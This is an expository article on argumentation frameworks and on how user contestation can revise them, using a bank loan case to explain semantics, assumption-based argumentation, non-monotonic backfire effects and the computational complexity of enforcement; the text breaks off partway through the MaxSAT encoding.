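# Revising argumentation frameworks in response to user contestation

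## Argument graphs, verdicts and what a user can contest

An argumentation framework, or argument graph, is a set of arguments and a relation that records which argument attacks which. Researchers in computational argumentation, a branch of artificial intelligence, devise rules for deciding which arguments to accept given these attacks, and a decision system can base its verdict on the accepted arguments. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) lists image classification, recommendation and fact-checking among recent uses.

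Argument graphs are appealing partly because anyone can inspect the reasons for a verdict. A person who disagrees can point to one argument or attack and explain what is wrong with it. Contestation is a challenge, with grounds, to a verdict, the reasoning behind it or the whole model. Redress is the change the system makes to its decision or reasoning after a successful contestation.

The running example is a loan case, simplified from one in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024). Jo applies to a bank for a loan, and the bank's system has two arguments. Argument *a* is "grant Jo the loan, because Jo is employed". Argument *b* is "Jo had career breaks". Argument *b* attacks *a*, and nothing attacks *b*.

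### Which arguments survive

The standard theory comes from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995), which defines a framework as a pair consisting of a set of arguments and a set of ordered pairs (x, y), where (x, y) means that x attacks y. The arguments have no inner structure at this level. In Jo's case, the set of arguments is {a, b} and the only attack is (b, a).

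A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. Dung called a set admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. The loan graph has four sets to check. {a, b} is not admissible because *b* attacks *a*. {a} is conflict-free but does not attack *b*, so it is not admissible either. {b} is admissible because *b* has no attackers, and the empty set is trivially admissible.

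A semantics is a rule that selects the sets of arguments a reasoner may accept together, called its extensions. Three semantics matter most here.

The grounded extension is the cautious choice, and a simple procedure finds it in any finite graph. The procedure starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, then repeatedly adds any arguments that the current set defends, until there are none left to add. In Dung's notation, F(S) is the set of arguments that S defends, and the grounded extension is the least set for which F(S) = S. For Jo, F(∅) = {b} and F({b}) = {b}, so the procedure stops after one step and the grounded extension is {b}. Argument *a* is outside it, so the bank refuses the loan.

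A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not part of any larger admissible set. Every graph has at least one, and some have several. In Dung's "Nixon diamond" example, A is the argument that Nixon is not a pacifist because he is a Republican, and B is the argument that he is a pacifist because he is a Quaker. A and B attack each other, so {A} and {B} are both preferred extensions. The grounded extension is empty because there is no unattacked argument to start from.

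A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it, so no argument is left undecided. Every stable extension is also preferred, but some graphs have no stable extension. For example, a graph whose only argument attacks itself has none, because that argument cannot belong to a conflict-free set and there is no other argument to attack it.

| Graph | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
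|---|---|---|---|
| Loan graph (*b* attacks *a*) | {b} | {b} | {b} |
| Nixon diamond | empty set | {A} and {B} | {A} and {B} |
| One self-attacking argument | empty set | empty set | none |

Where a semantics yields several extensions, the system needs a further convention to reach a verdict. An argument is credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one extension, and sceptically accepted if it belongs to all of them. Under preferred semantics, both Nixon arguments are accepted credulously but neither is accepted sceptically. Baumann, Doutre and colleagues (2021) note in *Enforcement in Formal Argumentation* that if a graph has no stable extension, every argument vacuously belongs to all of them and so counts as sceptically accepted. A bank that granted loans on that test would approve any applicant whose graph contained a self-attacking argument with no other attacker. Baumann and colleagues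 therefore also define a stricter mode that requires at least one extension to exist. A finite graph with no odd-length cycle of attacks always has a stable extension, so vacuous acceptance cannot occur there.

Sceptical acceptance under preferred semantics can still accept arguments that the grounded extension leaves out. Suppose an applicant's file gives two incompatible reasons for the same career break, training and parental leave. The two accounts attack each other, and each attacks the argument against the loan. There are two preferred extensions, one for each account, and both contain the argument for the loan. The grounded extension is empty because the procedure cannot resolve the conflict between the two accounts. A bank using grounded semantics would therefore not grant the loan, even though the argument for it is acceptable whichever account is chosen.

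Every semantics gives {b} for Jo's two-argument graph, but one more attack would change that. Suppose whoever drew the graph had added an attack from *a* to *b*, thinking that steady present employment answers a worry about past breaks. The graph would then have the same shape as the Nixon diamond, and Jo's loan would depend on whether the bank requires credulous or sceptical acceptance. Baumann and colleagues compare a change of semantics to a change in the standard of proof, as between a criminal and a civil case. So Jo could object to the arguments, the attacks or the standard that the bank applies to them, although the graph doesn't show that standard.

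### Where the arguments come from, and how strong they are

Dung's theory starts from a finished graph. In *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin explain that evaluating the graph is in practice the second of three steps, and they warn against treating it as a complete account of argumentation. A system first builds arguments and attacks from a body of knowledge, then applies a semantics, and then identifies which conclusions the accepted arguments support. The first step often matters more to someone who wants to contest a verdict, because it determines which arguments exist.

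Assumption-based argumentation (ABA) is one well-developed way to build the graph. Toni (2014), in *A tutorial on assumption-based argumentation*, sets out its three ingredients: rules, assumptions, and for each assumption a contrary, the statement that counts against it. An argument is a derivation of a conclusion from rules and assumptions. One argument attacks another by deriving the contrary of an assumption that the other relies on. Jo's case might look like this, with the arrow read as "if":

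- loan ← continuous employment
- continuous employment ← employed, unbroken record
- employed ← (a fact)
- career breaks ← (a fact)

"Unbroken record" is the only assumption, and its contrary is "career breaks". Argument *a* derives the loan from that assumption, and argument *b* derives the contrary. The rules also yield minor arguments that the two-argument graph leaves out, such as the bare fact that Jo is employed. *Assumption-Based Argumentation*, by Čyras, Fan and colleagues, summarises results showing that flat ABA frameworks, in which the rules never derive an assumption, are equivalent to Dung's graphs under all the usual semantics. The definitions above therefore apply unchanged.

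In ABA, attacks can only target assumptions, so nothing can attack an argument that rests on none. As written, *b* is such an argument, so Jo could not attack it with a letter from an employer explaining the career breaks. The bank could fix this by letting career breaks count against an applicant only on the further assumption that the applicant had no good excuse for them. Jo could then use the letter to attack that assumption. Whoever writes the rules therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, which steps a customer can dispute within the system and which can be disputed only by rewriting the rules.

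Acceptance in these graphs is all or nothing, but many decisions depend on degree. A quantitative bipolar framework (QBAF) adds a support relation to Dung's graph and gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before its attackers and supporters are counted. A gradual semantics then computes the final strength. Yin and colleagues give a toy example that classifies an animal as zebra, horse or tiger from two features, stripes and plant-eating, with every base score at 0.5. Both features support "zebra", raising its final strength to 0.875. For "horse" and for "tiger", one feature supports and the other attacks, so the two cancel and the strength stays at 0.5. If *a* and *b* in the loan graph both started at 0.5, the same semantics, which lowers an argument in proportion to the strength of its attacker, would leave *a* at 0.25. The bank would then need a cut-off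 for granting loans, and Jo could dispute new things, such as *b*'s base score. In the variant that Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) study in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Jo could also dispute the edge weight, a number for how much *b*'s attack should count.

### What a challenge can target

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish two responses to an unwelcome decision. Recourse means accepting the decision as correct and looking for what the person could change. Jo, for example, might work without a break for a few years and apply again. Contestation means presuming that the decision may be wrong and looking for evidence to overturn it.

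Researchers disagree about how far the term extends beyond that. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability narrowly, as providing information that a decision-subject can use to demand that a decision be revoked. This definition covers only past decisions and the laypeople subject to them. Leofante and colleagues use the term more broadly, to include a regulator who objects to a bank's policy before any customer complains. The broader notion is more useful for argument graphs, since a graph shows the policy as well as the verdict.

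Their account treats the decision system as a model that maps inputs to outputs. In the loan example the model consists of three rules:

1. If X is employed and has had no career breaks, X has continuous employment.
2. If X has continuous employment, X gets the loan.
3. If X does not have continuous employment, X does not get the loan.

A challenge can target a single output, the reasoning behind it, or the model as a whole. Jo can challenge the output by objecting to the refusal, without knowing how the system reached it. In the graph, this is a claim that *a* should be in the extension. Jo can challenge the reasoning by objecting to how rules 1 and 3 were applied, arguing either that these particular breaks should not have disqualified Jo as continuously employed or that lacking that status should not have led to the refusal. This objection concerns the attack from *b* to *a* in Jo's own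 graph. A challenge to the model concerns the general rule that generates such an attack for everyone with a gap in their record. Leofante and colleagues give the example of an objection to rule 2 itself, and also imagine a bank manager or regulator who reads rule 1 and suspects that its strict definition builds in a bias.

Leofante and colleagues set aside challenges to the input data as trivial, on the ground that correcting an input does not alter the model. That is true of a model made of rules, but in an argument graph, facts about the applicant are themselves arguments or parts of arguments. If the bank has confused Jo with somebody else and Jo never took a career break, correcting the error removes *b*, which is a revision of the graph like any other. A factual error of this kind is also among the strongest complaints a person can have.

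For a challenge to get anywhere, on this account, four things have to be in place: an explanation, grounds, interaction and redress.

Jo can protest against a refusal without knowing the reason for it, but to contest the reasoning, Jo needs the system to explain it. The kind of explanation matters. Suppose Jo's breaks were parental leave. A common type of explanation scores each input by its influence, and would show Jo that career breaks counted heavily. Leofante and colleagues argue that rules 1 and 3, applied to Jo, are more useful, because they let Jo object that the bank's idea of continuous employment penalises people who take parental leave. To object to the whole model, Jo would need an explanation of how it treats all applicants. In either case the explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it reflects how the system really reasons. Otherwise Jo may refute a rule that played no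 part in the refusal.

The challenger has to bring grounds. In the loan example these are evidence that Jo's employer encouraged the breaks for training. Leofante and colleagues require grounds but offer no test of when they are good enough, and here Freiesleben and colleagues go further. They show that popular explanation methods, even combined with sound intuitions about lending, can at most reveal that the model errs somewhere in the neighbourhood of the applicant's case. That is a weak reason to reverse this applicant's refusal. They name three kinds of evidence that should move a lender by the lender's own standards:

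- equally well-supported models disagree about the applicant;
- the lender holds wrong data about the applicant;
- the lender neglected a fact that would overrule the decision.

The training letter could be evidence of the last kind, if it bears on whether Jo will repay. The parental-leave complaint fits less well. Freiesleben and colleagues hold lenders to their own principles and deliberately set aside criticism of those principles, so if the bank means to penalise every break, their framework gives Jo no grounds to object. Leofante and colleagues' framework allows the complaint but leaves unclear who decides whether it has succeeded.

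The challenger and the system also have to interact, either in ordinary language or in a formal language designed for exchanges between programs. Leofante and colleagues criticise existing explanation methods for being one-shot, meaning that the applicant receives an explanation but cannot follow it up. The bank might respond to Jo's letter by asking whether the training was full-time, and the answer might change what Jo wants to argue.

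Redress comes last, and it marks the difference from ordinary explainable AI, which can explain a faulty decision without correcting it. In the loan example, redress might mean adding an exception to rule 1 for breaks due to training or parental leave.

In a position paper, Leofante and colleagues argue that argumentation is "ideally suited" to all this, based on separate lines of earlier work that each cover one or two of the requirements. They acknowledge that combining these into a complete system will take considerable engineering. Writing the policy down would also take work. Freiesleben and colleagues object that an earlier formal framework for contestation, by Henin and Le Métayer, needs a complete logical specification of the decision norms and an ordering of argument strengths, which few organisations could supply. A bank that wanted an argument graph to represent its whole lending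 policy would face much the same problem.

### After a successful challenge

If the bank accepts Jo's letter, it could delete the attack on *a* from Jo's graph and pay out the loan, but the next applicant with a training break would be refused for the same reason and have to contest the decision again. If the bank instead revised rule 1, every later applicant with such a break would benefit. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, call the ability to make the first kind of change local contestability and the second global contestability. They observe that earlier systems combining argument graphs with large language models offered only the local kind. Their system recommends treatments for brain tumours from graphs that all patients share, so a correction prompted by one patient's case can change the advice for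 others.

The more often a revision outlasts the case that prompted it, the more it matters who may make it. In the literature that Leofante and colleagues survey, the challengers include people subject to decisions, their representatives, groups bringing something like a class action, professionals and regulators. A legal right to contest one's own refusal does not obviously include a right to edit a rule that governs other people. Jo has good reason to want an exception for training breaks, but no particular reason to consider whether it is too wide. The bank, which in most of these systems also owns the graph, has the opposite bias because it bears the losses from defaults.

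## How one added argument or attack changes the verdict

Jo answers the refusal with a third argument, *c*, that the breaks were parental leave. We assume that the bank's rules now allow for a good excuse, so the graph becomes a chain in which *c* attacks *b* and *b* attacks *a*.

Only *c* is now unattacked, so the grounded procedure starts with F(∅) = {c}. Argument *c* attacks *b*, the only attacker of *a*, so it defends *a* and F({c}) = {a, c}. Applying F again adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {a, c} and the bank grants the loan.

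Jo has not given any new reason for granting the loan. Argument *a* is unchanged, and *b* still attacks it. But *c* defeats the one argument that kept *a* from being accepted, so *a* is accepted again, which researchers call reinstatement. The bank can reverse this by adding an argument *h*, "the leave ended a year before Jo returned to work", that attacks *c*. Then F(∅) = {h} and F({h}) = {b, h}, and the loan is refused again. In a simple chain like this one, each new argument added at the end reverses the verdict.

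### Additions and deletions

Adding *c* is one of several ways to change the graph. Baumann and colleagues call a change an expansion if it only adds arguments or attacks. An expansion is normal if every new attack involves at least one new argument. A normal expansion is strong if no old argument attacks a new one, and weak if no new argument attacks an old one. A local expansion adds only attacks between existing arguments.

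Deletions reverse these changes. A normal deletion removes arguments along with every attack to or from them, while a local deletion removes only attacks. The table shows each change applied to the original graph, where *b* attacks *a*.

| What Jo claims | Change to the graph | Type | Grounded extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| The breaks were parental leave | Add *c*, attacking *b* | Strong expansion | {a, c} |
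| The same, but the bank holds that the breaks also cast doubt on the excuse | Add *c*; *b* and *c* attack each other | Normal expansion, neither strong nor weak | empty set |
| Jo also deserves a discount for unbroken service | Add an argument that *b* attacks | Weak expansion | {b} |
| A steady job now answers any worry about past breaks | Add an attack from *a* to *b* | Local expansion | empty set |
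| Career breaks have no bearing on repayment | Remove the attack from *b* to *a* | Local deletion | {a, b} |
| Jo never took a career break | Remove *b* | Normal deletion | {a} |

Baumann and colleagues note that strong expansions are typical of debate, because people strengthen their own position by rebutting the other side. They regard weak expansions as largely an academic exercise. For example, Jo's claim to a discount cannot help with the loan because it attacks nothing.

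With the local expansion, Jo alleges a conflict between two arguments the bank already has. Grounded semantics then accepts neither argument, as in the Nixon diamond, so this achieves less than Jo might hope.

Three of the changes get Jo the loan, each on a different basis. With {a, c}, the bank accepts an excuse for the breaks. With {a, b}, it accepts that the breaks happened but treats them as irrelevant, and with {a}, it accepts that they never happened. If the dispute continues after the expansion, *h* can bring *b* back because *b* is still in the graph. After the normal deletion, the bank would have to make its case again from the start. Jo can withdraw *c* at will, but *b* is the bank's argument, so Jo can delete it only by getting the bank to withdraw it.

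Some changes do not affect the verdict. Once *c* is in the graph, removing the attack from *b* to *a* leaves the grounded extension at {a, c}, because *b* was already defeated. *Constraints and changes* (Doutre and Mailly, 2018) describes work by Boella and colleagues on when a change leaves the accepted arguments the same. Boella and colleagues call additions "refinements" and removals "abstractions".

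### What a new argument can do to the extensions

*Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Cayrol, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2010) classifies changes by comparing the extensions before and after. It defines seven types of change and studies in detail the effect of adding a single argument that interacts with at least one existing argument.

| Type of change | Extensions before | Extensions after |
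|---|---|---|
| Decisive | None, only the empty set, or several | Exactly one, and not empty |
| Restrictive | Several | Fewer, but at least two |
| Questioning | Any number | More than before, and at least two |
| Destructive | At least one that is not empty | None, or only the empty set |
| Expansive | Any number | The same number, each strictly containing an old one |
| Conservative | Any number | Exactly the same extensions |
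| Altering | Any number | The same number, but at least one old extension is not contained in any new one |

Adding Jo's argument *c* changes the grounded extension from {b} to {a, c}, so this is an altering change. Cayrol and colleagues list altering changes among the less desirable ones because they force a fresh look at the problem, though someone contesting a verdict usually wants that fresh look.

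They also give conditions for predicting the type of change without recomputing everything. Under grounded semantics, an accepted argument stays accepted unless the new argument indirectly attacks it, meaning that a path with an odd number of attacks leads from the new argument to the accepted one. If the grounded extension is not empty and the new argument attacks none of its members, they all stay accepted. The change is then expansive if the extension defends the new argument and conservative if it does not.

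The original extension is {b}, so Jo can dislodge *b* only with a new argument that attacks *b* itself. Even that may not be enough. If *h* had been in the graph from the start, *c* would have attacked *b* without dislodging it, because *h* would have defeated *c*.

Adding an argument causes a destructive change under grounded semantics if and only if the old extension is non-empty, the new argument attacks every previously unattacked argument, and something attacks the new argument. The second row of the earlier table meets this condition because *b* was the only unattacked argument, *c* attacks it, and *b* attacks back. Under preferred semantics, the same addition is questioning because it replaces the single extension {b} with two, {b} and {a, c}. Restrictive and questioning changes cannot happen under grounded semantics because it always gives exactly one extension.

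### From accepted arguments to decisions

Jo cares about one decision, which more than one argument may support. In *Revising option status in argument-based decision systems*, Amgoud and Vesic (2010) study how a new argument changes an option's status. In their model, a decision-maker chooses among mutually exclusive options. Each practical argument supports one option, while epistemic arguments support beliefs. Epistemic arguments can attack practical ones but not the other way round, which rules out wishful thinking. Practical arguments for different options conflict, and a preference ordering determines which attacks succeed. If two conflicting arguments are incomparable, they defeat each other.

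Under grounded semantics, an option is acceptable if at least one accepted argument supports it. It is rejected if it has supporting arguments but none is accepted, and non-supported if it has no supporting arguments. A non-supported option ranks above a rejected one. In the original loan graph, *a* is a practical argument for granting the loan and *b* is an epistemic argument. Granting is rejected and refusing is non-supported, so the bank refuses.

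Now suppose that, instead of *c*, Jo adds *g*, "grant the loan, because Jo's sister will guarantee it". Amgoud and Vesic prove that a rejected option becomes acceptable exactly when the new argument supports it and is itself accepted. Their test for whether the new argument is accepted is that, for each of its attackers, some already accepted argument attacks that attacker and is either epistemic or in favour of the same option. Nothing attacks *g*, so it passes. The extension grows from {b} to {b, g} and Jo gets the loan, although *a* is still out and nobody has answered *b*. Cayrol and colleagues would treat this addition as trivial because *g* interacts with no other argument, even though it changes the outcome for Jo.

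An acceptable option can also become rejected. This happens when three conditions hold together:

- the new argument supports a different option;
- no accepted epistemic argument defeats the new argument;
- the new argument defeats every secure argument for the old option, where an argument is secure if nothing defeats it or if accepted epistemic arguments defeat all its defeaters.

In one of Amgoud and Vesic's examples, the first option has two accepted arguments, while the second has a single argument that a factual objection defeats. Someone then offers a new argument for the second option, not comparable in strength with the other practical arguments. The new argument and those for the first option defeat each other, so the grounded extension contains none of them. Both options are therefore rejected, although the first had been ahead before the new argument was added.

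A new practical argument cannot, however, harm the option it supports. Amgoud and Vesic show that, under both grounded and preferred semantics, accepted arguments for an option stay accepted when someone adds another practical argument for it. Their results don't cover new claims of fact, such as Jo's *c*, which can harm the option they were meant to support.

### How a helpful argument can backfire

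Acceptance in argument graphs is non-monotonic, meaning that new information can remove conclusions that held before. Suppose the bank's file on Jo is larger than the two-argument graph. It contains *a*, *b* and two more arguments:

- *d*: "Jo's income is too low for the repayments", which attacks *a*;
- *e*: "the employer's records show a recent pay rise", which attacks *d*.

Suppose also that the bank learned of the career breaks in *b* from the same employer's records. Nothing attacks *b* or *e*, so F(∅) = {b, e}. This set defends no other argument because *b* attacks *a*. The bank refuses the loan, and *b* looks like the only obstacle.

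Jo knows that the employer keeps poor records and adds *f*: "the employer's records are unreliable". This attacks *b*, as Jo intended, but it also attacks *e*. The computation now runs as follows:

1. F(∅) = {f}, because nothing attacks *f*.
2. F({f}) = {d, f}, because *f* attacks *e*, the only attacker of *d*.
3. F({d, f}) = {d, f}, because nothing in the set attacks *d*, which attacks *a*.

Jo has defeated the objection about career breaks but revived the one about income, so the loan is still refused. If the bank had never raised *b*, complaining about the records would have lost Jo the loan. The graph of *a*, *d* and *e* has the grounded extension {a, e}, so the bank would have granted the loan if Jo had not complained.

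This happens because two paths of attacks lead from *f* to *a*. The path through *b* has two attacks, so *f* indirectly defends *a*. The path through *e* and *d* has three, so *f* also indirectly attacks *a*. Dung called such arguments controversial. Counting attacks along the paths shows that *f* could help or harm *a*, but one must still compute the outcome.

Computing the new verdict is easy for anyone who has the whole graph. Doutre and Mailly describe methods that recompute only the part of a graph that a change can affect. But Jo may not see the whole graph. An explanation of the original refusal would naturally cite *b* and leave out *d*, which was defeated at the time, so Jo would have no way of knowing that attacking the records was risky. A system could reduce this problem by showing Jo the result of a proposed argument before adding it to the file.

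### When the arguments come from rules

Argument *f* attacks both *b* and *e* because both rely on the employer's records. Someone editing the graph by hand could easily draw the attack on *b* and forget the one on *e*. The grounded extension would then be {a, e, f}, and the bank would grant the loan based on a pay rise documented only in records it had just accepted were unreliable.

In *Relating Abstract and Structured Accounts of Argumentation Dynamics*, Prakken (2023) gives an example with the same structure, in which the only available argument against one objection also defeats the answer to another. Prakken works in ASPIC+, a formalism that builds arguments from premises and strict and defeasible rules, and can use preferences to decide whether an attack succeeds. The paper shows that much work on changing graphs assumes that edits are possible even though the underlying rules may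 not permit them.

Deleting a single attack is one such edit. In the ABA version of the loan case from the previous section, *a* relies on the assumption "unbroken record". That assumption is an argument by itself, and it is also part of the argument for continuous employment, which is part of *a*. Since *b* derives the contrary of the assumption, *b* attacks all three arguments. As long as *a* is built this way, no change to the rules can remove the attack on *a* and keep the other two. The bank could drop the assumption from its definition of continuous employment, but then career breaks would not count against anyone under that definition. The deletion in the earlier table may therefore require the bank to change its policy or add a separate route to the loan, rather than just correct Jo's file.

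ASPIC+ has a similar restriction. A bank could neutralise some attacks by ranking the attacked argument above its attacker. But an undercutting attack, which is an argument that a defeasible rule does not apply in the given case, succeeds whatever the ranking.

Adding an attack can be impossible too, and the graph may not show it. In *On Dynamics in Structured Argumentation Formalisms*, Rapberger and Ulbricht (2023) construct two sets of ABA rules that produce the same graph. An argument in the first set rests on an assumption, while the corresponding argument in the second rests on nothing that anyone could dispute. A new fact contradicting the assumption therefore defeats only the first argument. Two banks could similarly show Jo identical graphs when only one of them allows *c* to be added. Rapberger and Ulbricht propose labelling each argument with its conclusion and its vulnerabilities,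 the statements that would count against it. At a bank that allows excuses, the label on *b* would list "good excuse". At the other bank the list would be empty, so Jo would know not to try attacking *b* there.

One new rule can also create many arguments. Rapberger and Ulbricht point out that the graph can be exponentially larger than the rules behind it, and is sometimes infinite. Suppose a lender sets ten conditions for a loan, and an applicant can prove each with either of two documents, assuming the document is genuine. That takes 21 rules, one for each document and one that combines the conditions. If the applicant supplies all twenty documents, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arguments for the loan. Evidence that one document is a forgery attacks 512 of them. If the lender instead adds a rule accepting a third document for one condition, and the applicant supplies it, the new rule creates another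 512 arguments.

Some of the new arguments may favour the other side. Prakken shows that adding a premise to support one argument can also complete another that nobody put forward. Jo's parental leave could have this effect if the bank's rules infer a dependent child from parental leave and higher living costs from a dependent child, and if *a* assumes ordinary living costs. The fact that supplies *c*, and so excuses the breaks, would then also supply a new attack on *a*, which gives the bank a different reason to refuse.

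Researchers have proposed several ways to keep edits to a graph consistent with the rules. Prakken fixes the set of premises and rules that a dispute could draw on, then allows only expansions that correspond to adding some of them. Wallner, in *Structural Constraints for Dynamic Operators in Abstract Argumentation*, keeps the abstract graph but constrains how its structure may change, to restore dependencies that the abstraction left out.

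*Comparative Expressivity for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (Proietti and Yuste-Ginel, 2025) helps to explain why such constraints are needed. It compares ASPIC+ systems with uncertain rules or premises to graphs in which each uncertain argument can be present or absent independently of the others. These graphs cannot represent every combination of arguments that the ASPIC+ systems produce, but graphs with added dependencies can. A dependency might require, for instance, that one argument is present whenever another is. If Jo could switch arguments on and off, the system would need a dependency of this kind to stop Jo from removing the argument for continuous employment while keeping *a*, which contains it. Someone would have to extract these dependencies from the rules, so it may be simpler to let Jo dispute the facts and assumptions directly and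 have the system rebuild the graph.

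## Computing the smallest revision that gives a wanted verdict

People who contest a decision usually know which verdict they want and need to find a change that produces it. Argumentation researchers call this problem enforcement, which means modifying a framework so that a chosen set of arguments becomes accepted. Ringo Baumann and Gerhard Brewka posed it in 2010. Later researchers have looked for the smallest such change or, in graphs with numerical strengths, for changes to the weights that produce a target strength.

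### Stating the problem

An enforcement problem has five ingredients:

- a starting framework F;
- a semantics σ;
- a desired set of arguments E;
- an acceptance mode, such as requiring E to lie within one extension or within all of them;
- the permitted changes, such as additions only.

Baumann and colleagues define a solution as a pair (G, τ), where G is a framework that a permitted change can produce from F, and τ is a semantics under which G accepts E in the chosen mode. Enforcement is strict if E must itself be an extension, and non-strict if E may be part of a larger one. It is conservative if τ is the original semantics and liberal if τ is a different one.

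In Jo's case, F is the original loan graph, in which *b* (the career breaks) attacks *a* (the argument for the loan). Let the semantics be preferred and the desired set {a}, which has to lie within at least one extension. Each of these changes achieves that:

| Change | Attacks changed | Preferred extensions | Strict? | Is *a* in every extension? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add *c* (parental leave), attacking *b* | 1 | {a, c} | no | yes |
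| Delete the attack from *b* to *a* | 1 | {a, b} | no | yes |
| Add an attack from *a* to *b* | 1 | {a} and {b} | yes | no |
| Delete *b* and its attack | 1 | {a} | yes | yes |

Strictness is an odd requirement for Jo to want. It rules out the first change, in which Jo gives an excuse, because the extension would then contain the excuse as well as *a*. Yet it allows the third change, which produces two rival extensions and doesn't help Jo if the bank requires sceptical acceptance.

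Liberal enforcement changes the semantics, and with it the standard of proof. It cannot help Jo, since grounded, preferred and stable semantics all give {b} on the original graph. But it would help the earlier applicant with two incompatible excuses for the same break, who gets the loan if the bank switches from grounded to preferred semantics. Doutre and Mailly propose operators that choose, from a list of semantics, one that minimises the changes to the graph. If the bank applies the same semantics to all its customers, however, switching for one applicant lowers the standard for everyone.

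### What the cost measures

All four changes in the table are the same size. Baumann, in *What Does it Take to Enforce an Argument?*, defines the distance between two frameworks as the number of attacks that are in one but not the other. He doesn't count added arguments, because an isolated argument neither creates nor settles a conflict. The size of the change needed to enforce E is the smallest distance produced by any permitted change that gets E accepted. It is 0 if the framework already accepts E and infinite if no permitted change works.

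This measure gives the same score to a letter explaining Jo's breaks and to the unexplained removal of the bank's objection. Baumann's formula for the minimum cost shows why. When the permitted changes include both additions and deletions, the cost under preferred semantics is the smallest value, over all sets S of existing arguments that contain E, of this sum:

(attacks between members of S) + (arguments outside S that attack S and that S does not attack back)

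The first term counts attacks to delete, and the second counts objections that new arguments must answer. For S = {a} the sum is 0 + 1, because *b* needs an answer. For S = {a, b} it is 1 + 0, because the attack from *b* to *a* must be deleted. Deleting an attack and answering an objection each add 1 to the total, so the formula does not favour giving a reason over deleting an attack.

If the rules allow only additions, S must be conflict-free and the first term disappears. Baumann proves that strong expansions, in which no old argument attacks a new one, always reach this minimum. Also allowing other kinds of addition never lowers it.

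The set S can also include arguments already in the file. In the larger file from the previous section, *d* (low income) also attacks *a*, and *e* (a recent pay rise) attacks *d*. With S = {a} there are two unanswered attackers, but with S = {a, e} there is only *b*, so the minimum number of changes is still 1. Without *e* in the file, it would be 2. The bank would refuse the loan in either case, so files with the same verdict can need different numbers of changes to reverse it. Baumann calls two frameworks minimal change equivalent if enforcing any given set of arguments takes the same minimum number of changes in both, and shows that frameworks with identical extensions may not be equivalent in this sense.

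A bank might therefore tell refused applicants how many attacks separate them from approval, but even when the number is small, the case may be hard to make. Baumann and colleagues give an example in which two objections attack an argument, a single reply attacks both objections, and a rebuttal attacks the reply. The argument can be saved by two new attacks, one on each objection, or by one new attack on the rebuttal. They suggest that the second option is more desirable because it needs fewer attacks. Suppose the objections are two unpaid bills, the reply is that both belong to somebody with the same name, and the rebuttal is that an identity check matched them to Jo. Jo may find it much easier to produce two receipts than to discredit the identity check.

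### What is possible and what is not

Adding arguments cannot enforce a set in which one member attacks another. Suppose Jo wants the bank to accept both *a* and *b*, so that the breaks stay on record and the loan goes ahead. Expansions delete nothing, so the attack from *b* to *a* remains. Since all the semantics discussed here require extensions to be conflict-free, Jo would have to get that attack deleted.

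A normal expansion cannot strictly enforce a set that is not already admissible, because every new attack must involve a new argument. In Jo's case, *a* cannot gain its own attack on *b*. Jo can add *c* to defend *a*, but then *c* belongs to the extension too. Under stable or preferred semantics, a weak expansion, whose new arguments attack no old ones, cannot even put a set inside an extension if no extension contained it before.

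The main positive result, from Baumann and colleagues, is that any conflict-free set can be non-strictly enforced by some strong expansion, under every semantics used here. The expansion adds one new argument that attacks everything outside the set. In a loan file, that argument would amount to "everything else in this file is wrong". The theorem assumes that such an argument is available, but a system that builds its arguments from rules and evidence may be unable to produce one.

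Adding attacks between existing arguments can also enforce any conflict-free set under preferred semantics, as the attack from *a* to *b* did. Enforcing a set is harder under grounded semantics because the procedure starts from unattacked arguments, and adding attacks cannot create one. In the loan graph, only *b* is unattacked, so no new attack between *a* and *b* can bring *a* into the grounded extension.

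If the arguments stay fixed but attacks can be both added and deleted, every non-empty set is enforceable, even {a, b}. We can enforce the desired set by deleting all the attacks and then making each of its members attack every argument outside the set. The interesting question is how few changes are enough.

### Finding the cheapest change

*Complexity Results and Algorithms for Extension Enforcement in Abstract Argumentation* (Wallner, Niskanen and Järvisalo, 2017) studies this fixed-argument version, which Coste-Marquis and colleagues proposed in 2015. One reason to allow changes to attacks is that people often leave premises unstated, so whoever draws the graph has to guess them and may draw an attack that the speaker never intended.

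Wallner and colleagues ask how hard it is to decide whether *k* changes to the attacks are enough to give the wanted verdict. Their results below cover the main semantics, including complete semantics, which selects every admissible set that contains all the arguments it defends.

| Semantics | Strict | Non-strict |
|---|---|---|
| Admissible sets | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Stable | polynomial time | NP-complete |
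| Complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Grounded | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Preferred | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | NP-complete |

Polynomial time means an efficient algorithm exists. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds one quickly in every case. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are thought to be even harder, because just checking a proposed solution can be hard.

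Strict enforcement is easy for stable semantics because the desired set is fully specified. An algorithm deletes every attack inside the set, then adds one attack on each outside argument that the set does not yet attack. Non-strict enforcement is harder because the algorithm must also find which other arguments should join the set. Strict enforcement under preferred semantics is the hardest case in the table because the algorithm must ensure the set is maximal by ruling out every larger admissible set that contains it.

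The grounded row matters most for a bank that wants a cautious semantics. Finding the smallest revision that alters the grounded extension is difficult, even though the extension itself is easy to compute. One change in a distant part of the graph might set off a chain of reinstatements that reaches *a*, and there is no simple way to find that change.

These are worst-case results, and modern solvers handle many NP-complete problems well in practice. Wallner and colleagues use MaxSAT solvers, which take a set of true-or-false variables and two kinds of condition. The solver must satisfy every hard condition and breaks as few soft ones as it can. In their encoding, which Baumann and colleagues also set out, one variable for each argument records whether it is in the accepted set. One variable for each ordered pair of arguments records whether the first attacks the second in the revised graph.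 For non-strict enforcement of an admissible set, the hard conditions are:

1. Every desired argument is in the set.
2. If x attacks y, then x and y are not both in the set.
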